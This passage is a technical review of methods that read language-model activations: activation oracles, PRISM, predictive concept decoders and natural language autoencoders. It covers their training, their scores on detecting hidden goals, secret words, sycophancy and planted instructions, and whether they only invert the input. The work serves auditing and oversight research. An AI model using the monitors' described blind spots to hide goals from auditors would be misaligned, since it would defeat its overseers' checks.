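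Bauer and colleagues measured the effect on AObench, a set of eleven tests they built in response to criticisms in the MATS study. They adjusted the scores so that guessing gives 0. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the average from 0.244 to 0.310. They then also trained on text that the target model had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and inserted the activations at greater strength. With all these changes combined, the average was 0.435.

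The answers also became more specific, with the specificity score rising from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. False claims increased at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new questions, because errors are easier to detect when an oracle makes specific claims. The later changes reduced them. They describe the gains in capability as marginal but those in usability as substantial. Oracles trained on particular tasks matched linear probes fairly consistently but never clearly beat them.

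They also think the MATS study underestimated oracles. One of its tests was to detect sycophancy, meaning that the target model had changed its answer to agree with the user. On their own version of this test, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "No" to nearly everything. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. Its AUC, the chance that a random sycophantic case scores higher than a random honest one, was 0.83.

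This is a good reason not to rely on the yes-or-no answers, but it may not fully explain the earlier result. The MATS researchers' low figure, 0.60, was also an AUC, so an oracle that always said "No" would account for it only if they had calculated it from the answers themselves. They used just 20 prompts and a different target model, which could easily explain the gap.

Bauer and colleagues' second objection is that oracles do much better with more activations. When asked to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with a single activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was slightly better than the target model's own when it answered the same question from the full text.

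### Restricting what the reader sees or writes

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to fix this by placing a narrow channel between the activations and the reader. An encoder compares each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps only the 16 that match most strongly:

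$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector for the reader. The encoder doesn't receive the question as input, so its selection can't be tailored to the answer.

The encoder and reader first train together to predict how a passage of web text continues, using the target model's activations on an earlier part of the passage. The encoder then stays fixed while the reader learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether they are married. With enough training on web text, the system did about as well as a LatentQA reader with access to the full activations on two attributes left out of the question-answering training, gender and age.

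The benefit is that a person can look up which concepts were active. When the target model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, while the reader's answer mentioned legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which is a useful lead, but showing that liability affected the refusal would require an intervention. The labels can also be hard to interpret. In one example, the target model had been told that its user was male, and the relevant concepts were labeled "Jeff" and "Luis".

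Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, restrict the output instead. Their reader answers no questions. It takes activations from the last 128 tokens of a model's response and always writes a list of the instructions the model was given. After ordinary supervised training, it goes through reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge scores each list:

$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination} - \text{length penalty}$$

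Coverage is the share of the real instructions that appear in the list, and hallucination is the share of listed items with no support. Missing an instruction carries a larger penalty than inventing one because an auditor can see an invented item and check it. The length penalty discourages both padding the list and putting everything into one item.

Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts, half of which contained either a covert goal or an instruction planted in content such as an email or web page. For comparison, they trained an activation oracle for the same target model, Qwen3.5-9B, and gave GPT-5.5 the text of the response but no activations.

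| Reader | All instructions recovered | Covert or planted ones recovered |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 77% | 76% |
| Activation oracle | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 59% | 55% |

PRISM did much better than the oracle, as expected, since it was trained for exactly this task. But GPT-5.5 also beat the oracle, without seeing any activations. PRISM may also get much of its information from the response. It still recovered 54% of the instructions when the researchers stopped the response tokens from attending to the prompt while collecting the activations.

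PRISM can list an instruction that the model is not following. On one set of 1,500 harmful prompts, Qwen3.5-9B complied with none, yet PRISM recovered 62% of the harmful instructions. This happens because PRISM was trained on labels that record what each prompt asked for, regardless of what the model then did.

### Learning only from known answers

Every reader so far was trained on answers that a person, a dataset or a document could already supply. In the pirate example, the answer marked correct is "Like a pirate" even if the target model ignored the instruction. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only conversations in which the target model's answers to several questions fit the labelled assumption. But this works only for properties that show up in the model's behaviour, and nobody can write a label for a conclusion that the model reached but never expressed.

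Training on known answers also rewards the oracle for being right, whether or not the target model had worked out the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues about a user without putting them together. An oracle that has learned to predict demographics might combine the clues itself and answer that the user is Irish. That could be true even though the target model never inferred it. An oracle also answers only the question it is given, so it can easily miss a problem that nobody has thought to ask about.

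The Taboo results show that readers can sometimes go beyond their training data, since no training example involved a secret word. But the experimenters could check the oracle's answers only because they had chosen the word themselves. Training a reader to predict nearby text requires no labels, but it trains the reader to give information about the text around an activation. A natural language autoencoder also needs no labels, and its training signal comes from the activation itself.

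## How does a natural language autoencoder turn a state into text and back?

An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which the first learns to compress an input into a restricted code and the second learns to rebuild the input from that code. A sparse autoencoder's code is a few directions from its dictionary, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a few short paragraphs of English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the two halves of the autoencoder the activation verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. They call the text an explanation, whether or not it is true. They train both halves so that the reconstructor can rebuild the original activation as closely as possible from the text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, calls the conversion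 to text and back a round trip.

Several people arrived at this idea separately. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture called a Consistency Lens. While in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and with some early advice from Roger, Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method that the company published. At about the same time, Chalnev developed cycle-consistent activation oracles. The name refers to a translation test in which a sentence translated from English to French and back should come out roughly unchanged. Chalnev's method also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and uses supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used slightly different training, and they also applied their method to Anthropic's production models and tested it as an auditing tool.

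### From activation to text

Suppose the target model is processing an article about the Korean royal court and has reached "the Annals of the Jos". The researchers save the last token's activation at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The verbalizer is a language model with the same architecture as the target. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe the content of a vector and a placeholder token, as in Patchscopes. The saved activation, scaled to a fixed length, replaces the placeholder's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total. It receives neither the article nor any other activation.

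The scaling matters because the vector comes from deep inside one network and enters another at the beginning. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the vector much longer than a typical embedding. A good rule was to match the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer they were reading. A layer's update changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's, so they suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches layers that can interpret it. They haven't studied this carefully, but they found that the verbalizer is sensitive to the vector's length.

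### From text to activation

The reconstructor also has the target's architecture, but it stops at the layer the activation came from, so it is smaller than the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-27B, *NLA Models* (kitft) lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion.

The reconstructor reads the explanation inside a short fixed prompt that presents it as a summary of some text. If $g(z)$ is its activation at the end of that prompt, where $z$ is the explanation, its output is

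$$\hat h = W g(z) + b$$

Training determines the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. They are necessary because a model that has just read a summary of an article is in a different state from one that is partway through the article. Šekrst and Geld describe these states as lying in two regions of the same space, and $W$ and $b$ as mapping vectors from one region to the other.

### Scoring the round trip

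Both halves train to reduce the same error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The formula gives the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might write for each.

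An error of 0.15 means little on its own, because it could be small for activations that vary a lot and large for activations that are all nearly the same. The researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\right]}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$. If that error is 0.50 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than guessing the average gets a negative score.

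The researchers scale every activation to length 1 before they compute the error. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Training therefore compares only directions and discards any information in an activation's length, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out. In this example, the error of 0.15 corresponds to a cosine of 0.925. The FVE of 0.70 is lower but more informative, because it takes into account how well a constant guess would do. Always guessing the average direction would already give an average cosine of about 0.71.

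Both numbers compare vectors. An FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the explanations are true.

### Why the two halves train differently

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with a text as the input and a known activation as the target. A small change to one of the reconstructor's weights produces a small change in the error, so the training software can calculate how each weight affects the error and adjust them all to reduce it.

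This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the words it samples. A small change to a weight might raise the probability of "Korean" from 0.61 to 0.62, but sampling still produces either "Korean" or another word, with nothing in between, so no gradient can pass back through it.

The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, with the reconstructor supplying the reward. For the open models, they used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and each explanation gets a reward $r_i$, which is higher when the error is lower. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group:

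$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four explanations have errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. Training makes the words of the first two more probable and the words of the last two less probable. This works without identifying which words made an explanation good, because over many activations useful words tend to appear in better explanations.

Each training step updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor on the same batch. The reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's explanations and also scores them. Neither has to imitate a correct explanation at this stage, so the researchers can take activations from any text.

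Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the error as the reward because Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces extremely long activations, whose errors would otherwise dominate training. Scaling every activation to length 1 later solved that problem. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave clearly better-written explanations at the same FVE.

### Starting from Claude's guesses

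Without further training, two copies of the target model make a poor autoencoder. The verbalizer has never received a deep activation in place of an embedding, so it writes nonsense that the reconstructor can't learn much from. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised stage called the warm start.

Researchers cut passages of text off at random points and save the last token's activation. They then give Claude Opus 4.5 the text up to that point and ask it to name the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. For the passage ending in "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty was incomplete, that the text was a formal historical chronicle and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

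This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. But Claude wrote its summaries without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions steer Claude toward particular answers and introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly web-like text instead of chats, in which Claude might try to guess what the assistant was thinking.

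The later training doesn't necessarily correct a bad start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder started on implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as one started on plausible statements, but kept writing implausible ones.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{AV} \parallel \mathrm{AV}_{\text{init}})$, discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting point. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the verbalizer's word probabilities have changed since the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty helps keep the text fluent, which the reconstruction error doesn't measure. In some early runs without a warm start, the FVE rose while the text degenerated into gibberish that only the reconstructor could use. Even with the warm start and the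 penalty, the writing got steadily worse during training.

### What improves with training

The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. The FVE grew roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests with known answers to find out whether the explanations also became more informative. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one in which the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions. A black square either always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and a grader has to work out from the explanation which kind of option it marks. The explanations also gave information about users, such as gender or occupation, that the target model could infer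 from the conversation.

Scores on all five tests improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%, so most of the ability was present early in training. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ, which weakens the comparison, but it is still a reason not to treat FVE as a measure of how useful an autoencoder is. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing stages of training but can't show that the explanations contain anything beyond the input.

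Bazzani and Mossing followed the training more closely on Qwen3-8B. They trained four versions of the autoencoder three times each, for 500 steps, with eight explanations for each activation. In the first 100 steps, scores on every test improved dramatically. After that, the tests diverged:

| Test | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| Name a hidden secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
| Name a concept added by steering | Kept improving for most of training |
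| Identify whether a hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| Infer the age of a blog's author | Little change |
| Infer when a book was written | Declined |
| Name a plausible method for solving a maths problem | Declined |

The reconstruction kept improving even as the last two scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that when space is limited, training replaces information that would interest an auditor with information that does more to reduce the error. For instance, an activation might contain the period of a book, but the exact wording of the last sentence could account for more of its variance. The scores that didn't change with further training may have a different explanation, such as activations that contain little of the relevant information.

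The skills a verbalizer learns carry over to other tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers for Opus 4.6 to answer questions, as activation oracles do, and the verbalizers did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the warm-start version sometimes did better than later ones. Training first to predict the text that came before an activation was often about as good and took less compute.

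### How much can 500 tokens hold?

A token from a vocabulary of size $V$ can carry at most $\log_2 V$ bits. Gemma-3-27B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which gives 18 bits per token, so 500 tokens can carry at most about 9,000 bits. Each of its activations consists of 5,376 numbers, which take up about 86,000 bits in a common 16-bit format, nearly ten times as many. The gap is wider in practice because fluent English is predictable. At 3 bits per token, for example, a 500-token explanation would carry only 1,500 bits.

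An explanation can't specify every possible activation exactly, but most possible activations never occur, so this limit is weak evidence about how much useful information the explanation loses. The text up to a token determines the activation, apart from small rounding effects. If that text were 100 tokens long, the verbalizer could copy it out in fewer than 2,000 bits, and the reconstructor could in principle rebuild the activation exactly from the copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out a complete copy by using activations from contexts longer than the explanation, although the explanations sometimes quote sentences from the text.

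An approximate reconstruction also takes much less information than an exact one. For a vector of $d$ numbers, information theory puts a ceiling on the average number of bits needed to reach a given FVE:

$$R \le \frac{d}{2} \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{FVE}}$$

Reconstructing 5,376 numbers with an FVE of 0.70 takes about 4,700 bits, well under the limit of 9,000. The true requirement should be even lower, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

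The size of the text therefore doesn't prevent a fairly good reconstruction. Which part of the activation is missing matters more, because directions that account for little variance can still be important. The difference between "the user is testing me" and "the user is not testing me" might take up a tiny part of an activation, so an autoencoder could lose it with little effect on its FVE.

### The cost, and the limits of one layer

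For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines, each with eight H100s (chips made for AI data centres), or 576 processor-hours. It raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The warm start took additional computing time, and a frontier model would need far more.

Using a trained autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing the activation at each token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe longer transcripts in full. They also rule out using the autoencoder to read every token during a model's training, though probes or sparse autoencoders might need little enough computation for that.

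Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This works only if the information is spread over many tokens. When Qwen3-8B made up a fact, most activations in the invented passage carried some sign of it, so averaging over that passage made the invention easier to detect. But the secret words in the Taboo models showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted them.

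Each of the original autoencoders also reads only one layer, and the choice of layer matters, as it does for activation oracles. In one of Anthropic's audits, text from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the idea behind a model's hidden goal, while text from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

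Bazzani and Mossing addressed this by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only one. The new version was better at naming secret words that were clearer in earlier layers, and it did about as well as the original or better on the other tests. Having the reconstructor rebuild more layers brought no clear benefit.

In another experiment, the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. It began copying the original text, and its explanations shared runs of 11.2 tokens with that text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The FVE was about 0.8, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached 0.64. Much of a high FVE can therefore come from the few words just before the activation.

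### Reading fine-tuned models

A verbalizer is trained on the activations of one model, but an auditor will often want to examine a fine-tuned version of that model. Training a new autoencoder for every version would be too expensive. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's autoencoder still works on a fine-tuned version, using the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models.

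An autoencoder trained on one model mostly still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. On neutral prompts, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose by about 0.09 for the Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B and by about 0.05 for those of the two Gemma models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the secret word. Extensive further training on code had changed Qwen2.5-Coder so much that the original autoencoder was useless on it. The increases don't necessarily mean that the verbalizer described the fine-tuned models' activations better. Blasi Núñez and colleagues divided every error by the variance of the original model's activations, so the FVE would also rise if the fine-tuned activations were more alike.

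*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also applied released verbalizers, without retraining them, to Taboo models. Three versions of the same model, each with a different hidden word, received identical text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. The verbalizer can't have got these answers just by recovering the text from the activations.

### Describing the difference between two activations

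Karvonen and colleagues had an oracle describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. An auditor can also give this difference to a verbalizer, but the verbalizer was not trained on such vectors, so its description is useful only if subtracting activations changes the text in a sensible way.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took activations for the first three words from the original model, calculated $h_{\text{king}} - h_{\text{man}} + h_{\text{woman}}$ and gave the result to the verbalizer. Across 30,176 combinations, 80–87% of the explanations contained the fourth word, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Some answers might have come from simple association, as when "Baghdad" alone suggests "Iraq", but the combined vector still produced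 the answer 77–82% of the time in cases where the third word alone never did.

This is some of the better evidence that activations have parts that combine regularly. It supports language-like organisation only for relations between single words, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense, and not for relations like who chased whom. The verbalizer also named the answer reliably only when the activations came from the word itself, and almost never when they came from the slightly later token that names the speaker's role.

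For most of the Taboo models, the method's explanations of the differences named the secret word. The best tokens to examine were often those before the user's message, in the system prompt or the formatting around it. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations there are the same whatever the user asks, and an auditor could find the word before the model had written anything. But the verbalizer's explanations included "book" for every model, even those hiding other words, so an auditor who saw "book" would have to compare several models before trusting it.

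The results were weaker for models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. The test resembled the one that Karvonen and colleagues used, with an AI agent guessing the purpose of the fine-tuning and scores from 1 to 5:

| Information given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Conversations with the models only | 1.80 |

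The activation difference lens combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering, and needs no training. The autoencoder's explanations tended to describe the format first, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing, so the agent took the format to be the important part. The explanations probably emphasized format because Claude's summaries in the warm start had to describe the kind of text as well as its content.

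Blasi Núñez and colleagues then continued the reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On Taboo models not used in the training, this raised the share of explanations that named the word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

Other kinds of vector work less predictably. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer individual directions from a sparse autoencoder and got passable descriptions of some of them. But when they gave the reconstructor an existing label for a direction, its output was almost always far from that direction. The experiments were informal, but they suggest that the reconstructor depends on text like the verbalizer's and can't reliably turn an arbitrary phrase into a vector.

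### Describing a computation

An activation is the result of many layers of processing, and a description of it doesn't explain what those layers did. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural language transcoder to fill this gap. Its verbalizer receives the change between an earlier layer $N$ and a later layer $M$, and its reconstructor has to rebuild that change from the text:

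$$\Delta = h_M - h_N$$

This change is the sum of the updates from the layers in between.

Hao first tried the method on the whole of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with 24 layers. For the warm start, another model used the text and the logit lens results from before and after the layers to write short descriptions of which words the layers had made more or less likely. The FVE was 0.119 after this stage and 0.503 after reinforcement learning. When Hao put the rebuilt change back into the target model's final prediction, the top choice matched the original 29.5% of the time, up from 11.9%.

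Hao then checked 100 explanations by hand. The prediction about what the model would write next was plausible in 48, and the claims about which words had become more or less likely were correct in 48. Twenty met both criteria, compared with about 23 expected if the two were unrelated. In this sample, explanations with plausible predictions were therefore no more likely than the others to describe the change correctly.

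A larger model might do better, and Hao plans to try one with 7 billion parameters. But even a perfect transcoder of this kind would describe only the total change. Two networks could make the same change by different steps, so the reconstructor could work equally well from an explanation that described the wrong steps.

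## Does the text describe the model, or only its input?

A reader model's description of a target model's activations can be true even if none of it comes from the target's own processing. Suppose the target processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reader, given the target's activations, writes that this person comes from Pakistan. The reader might have recovered an earlier sentence in the input that mentioned his childhood in Lahore. The target might have learned about Aziz in training and recalled his country. Or the reader might have recovered only the name and guessed the country from it.

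We can learn what the target knows from the answer only if the target recalled the country. Li and colleagues call such content privileged information, a term from philosophy for knowledge about an agent's state that others can't directly observe. For language models, they define it as information that researchers can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. On a strict reading, this definition excludes any fact that the target would state if asked. Their main test is looser because it uses facts that the target can state. It checks whether a reader can find these facts in activations from a prompt that doesn't contain them.

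### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that earlier studies had used to show that readers work. The target model processes a phrase about a familiar thing, such as New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the reader must name a related fact, such as the country's currency. In other questions, the reader must name an athlete's sport, the company behind a product or the constellation that contains a star.

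They tested Patchscopes and a reader trained with Pan and colleagues' method. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original phrase and the question, with no activations. These are the averages over six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| Trained reader | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

For Llama, the trained reader did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and worse on the countries that foods come from (45% against 58%). Patchscopes was also unstable, and its average on Llama rose from 38% to 49% when the same experiment ran one step at a time instead of in parallel on several processors.

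These results don't show that the trained reader didn't use the target's knowledge. The text-only model was the same model as the target, so it had the same knowledge and would compute similar activations when given the text about the coin. A reader that perfectly reported what the target had recalled might also have scored 64%. The benchmark can't distinguish such a reader from one that recovers the phrase and works out the answer itself.

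### Rebuilding the input

Li and colleagues next tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to make this possible. They trained a model, called an inverter, on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce each passage from its layer-15 activations.

Given the activations of every token, the inverter rebuilt the benchmark's phrases almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Given only one token's activation, its best score was 13, and the rebuilt text kept the form of the sentence but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

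Li and colleagues then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked the benchmark questions. It averaged 64% when the text was rebuilt from all the activations, the same as the trained reader, and about 30% when the text was rebuilt from a single activation. Patchscopes scored higher than that 30%, but most of its score came from getting many guesses at each question.

Text inversion could therefore account for the trained reader's whole average. This doesn't show that the reader works by inversion, since the inverter is a different model trained for a different task. To find out whether it does, Li and colleagues needed questions that couldn't be answered from the input text.

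### People who don't exist

Researchers created PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people who each have a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. The target then processed only "My name is" and the person's name, and the reader, which had not been trained on these people, had to supply the other facts.

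There are three versions of the dataset. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the same facts among the people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays Zephyrball. For Llama, the scores on the country question were:

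| Version | Text only | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods also scored zero on the other five fantasy questions. On the shuffled version, Patchscopes scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games, but a text-only model given 32 guesses, one for each of Llama's layers, scored 19% on both.

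If Li and colleagues had tested only the original version, the trained reader's 72% would have looked like good evidence of privileged information. But in a further check on the shuffled model, the reader named the country that the target had learned for a person 3% of the time, and the country that fitted the person's name 94% of the time.

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the reader relied on its own knowledge. It may well have, but the target had also learned in its earlier training that people called Mohammad Aziz often come from Pakistan, and its activations could still have represented that association after the fine-tuning. The check shows that the reader missed what the target had just learned, but it doesn't show which model the stereotype came from.

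### A reader that knows too much

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. In one test, they taught the target about all 200 people and the reader about 160, and then asked about the other 40. In another, they taught only the reader, and the target was an ordinary Llama that had never come across any of these people. Averaged over the six questions, the results were:

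| Which model had learned about the fantasy world | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only (first fantasy dataset) | 0% | 0% |
| Target and reader | 24% | 35% |
| Reader only | 27% | 37% |

A reader that faithfully described the target should have scored zero when only the reader had the facts. Instead, both methods scored about as well as when the target had them too. Some right answers may have been lucky, because guessing among ten options succeeds at least 10% of the time. But even a lucky guess had to use a name like "Zephyrball", which in this test could only have come from the reader.

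The trained reader's answer can also come from the question. In one example, the activations came from the phrase about New Zealand's coin. The reader's output agreed with a question worded to claim that the official currency must be the shekel, but when the wording only suggested the forint as a possibility, the output corrected it to the New Zealand dollar.

### Were the facts there to find?

A reader can't recover a fact from activations that don't contain it. The fine-tuned target had learned some facts about the fantasy people. It recalled 86% of their countries and 50% of their board games when completing sentences about them, while an ordinary Llama recalled none. But the readers got activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and nothing in that sentence requires the target to retrieve a board game. The target may retrieve a fact only when the text requires it.

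Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the larger fantasy dataset to look for the facts directly in the activations. The probes averaged about 25% on people left out of their training, nearly the same as the trained reader. If that is close to the most that anyone could extract, the reader did about as well as possible. But each probe learned from only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers per activation, so it may have missed facts that were there.

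The zeros on the fantasy version are also hard to interpret because a reader that has never seen "Zephyrball" would have to spell out an unfamiliar word from an activation, which is much harder than choosing a familiar sport. The shuffled version is fairer because the possible answers are familiar to any language model. The trained reader still scored only 0–8% on it, so unfamiliar words weren't the only reason it failed.

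In another test by Li and colleagues, a Patchscopes reader did recover some information specific to the target. The target processed a description of a person from the shuffled dataset, ending in "Their name is". The reader, which had learned only the original dataset, got part of the name right up to 14% of the time in late layers, but never the full name. The same reader scored zero when the target had learned the original dataset. Li and colleagues point out that the target was about to write the first name. A closely related model can then finish the target's computation by continuing from the same layer. The reader recovered real information about the target, but anyone could get the same information by letting the target write one more word.

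The main experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the trained reader learned only from questions about system prompts. Li and colleagues leave open whether larger models would do better.

### Activation oracles take the test

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on a version of PersonaQA. The original data wasn't public, so they took advice from Li and colleagues and built their own shuffled set of 100 people. As in their other tests, the oracles had not been trained on the fine-tuned models' activations.

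For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the full training mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle reached 35%, although it did about as well with less varied training. Shuffling removes the hints in the names, and many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so 35% would be hard to reach by guessing. It is less clear that the 14% reflects information in the activations, because training can also teach a reader to give short, common answers such as "football", which would raise its score a little whatever the activations contained. Testing the same oracle on activations from a model that had never learned about these people would show how much of the improvement came from such answers.

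The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. But oracles for Llama and Qwen answered the yes-or-no questions more accurately than the fine-tuned targets did, so a poor answer from the target doesn't mean that its activations lack the fact.

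These results weaken Li and colleagues' suggestion that a reader may need the same training data as its target, and the experiments with secret words weaken it further. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the verbalizer named each model's own secret word at 12–25% of the positions where the text was identical.

But a secret word is easier to recover than a favourite drink. The fine-tuning made the word relevant to nearly everything the model does in the game, while a prompt containing only a name does little to make the model recall the drink. The oracles' low scores on PersonaQA are still consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that readers do poorly on facts that the prompt doesn't call for. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the MATS study, also attributes many of the oracles' apparent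 successes to text inversion, and notes that an oracle can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

### What a text-only baseline can rule out

Any test of a reader should therefore include a model that gets the same question and the target's text but no activations. This comparison is only useful if the text-only model has a fair chance to answer. On the original PersonaQA country question, the trained reader for Ministral scored 100% and the text-only model scored 3%. This gap is not strong evidence that the activations helped, because the text-only model mostly refused to answer or reached the 20-token limit before answering. On the shuffled version, the reader's score fell to 1%.

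For a fairer comparison, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task as their oracle but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. They argue that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no better than reading the text for monitoring what a model is doing, but could still show which activation contains a piece of information or help audit a different model.

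For some questions, reading the text has to be at least as good in principle. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, Denamganaï (2026) separates truths that the transcript settles, such as what the user asked for, from truths about the model's own processing. If $T$ is a truth that the transcript $x$ settles, $h$ is an activation and $z$ is the explanation, then

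$$I(T; z) \le I(T; h) \le I(T; x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. The target computes the activation from the transcript and the reader writes the explanation from the activation, so neither step can add information about the transcript.

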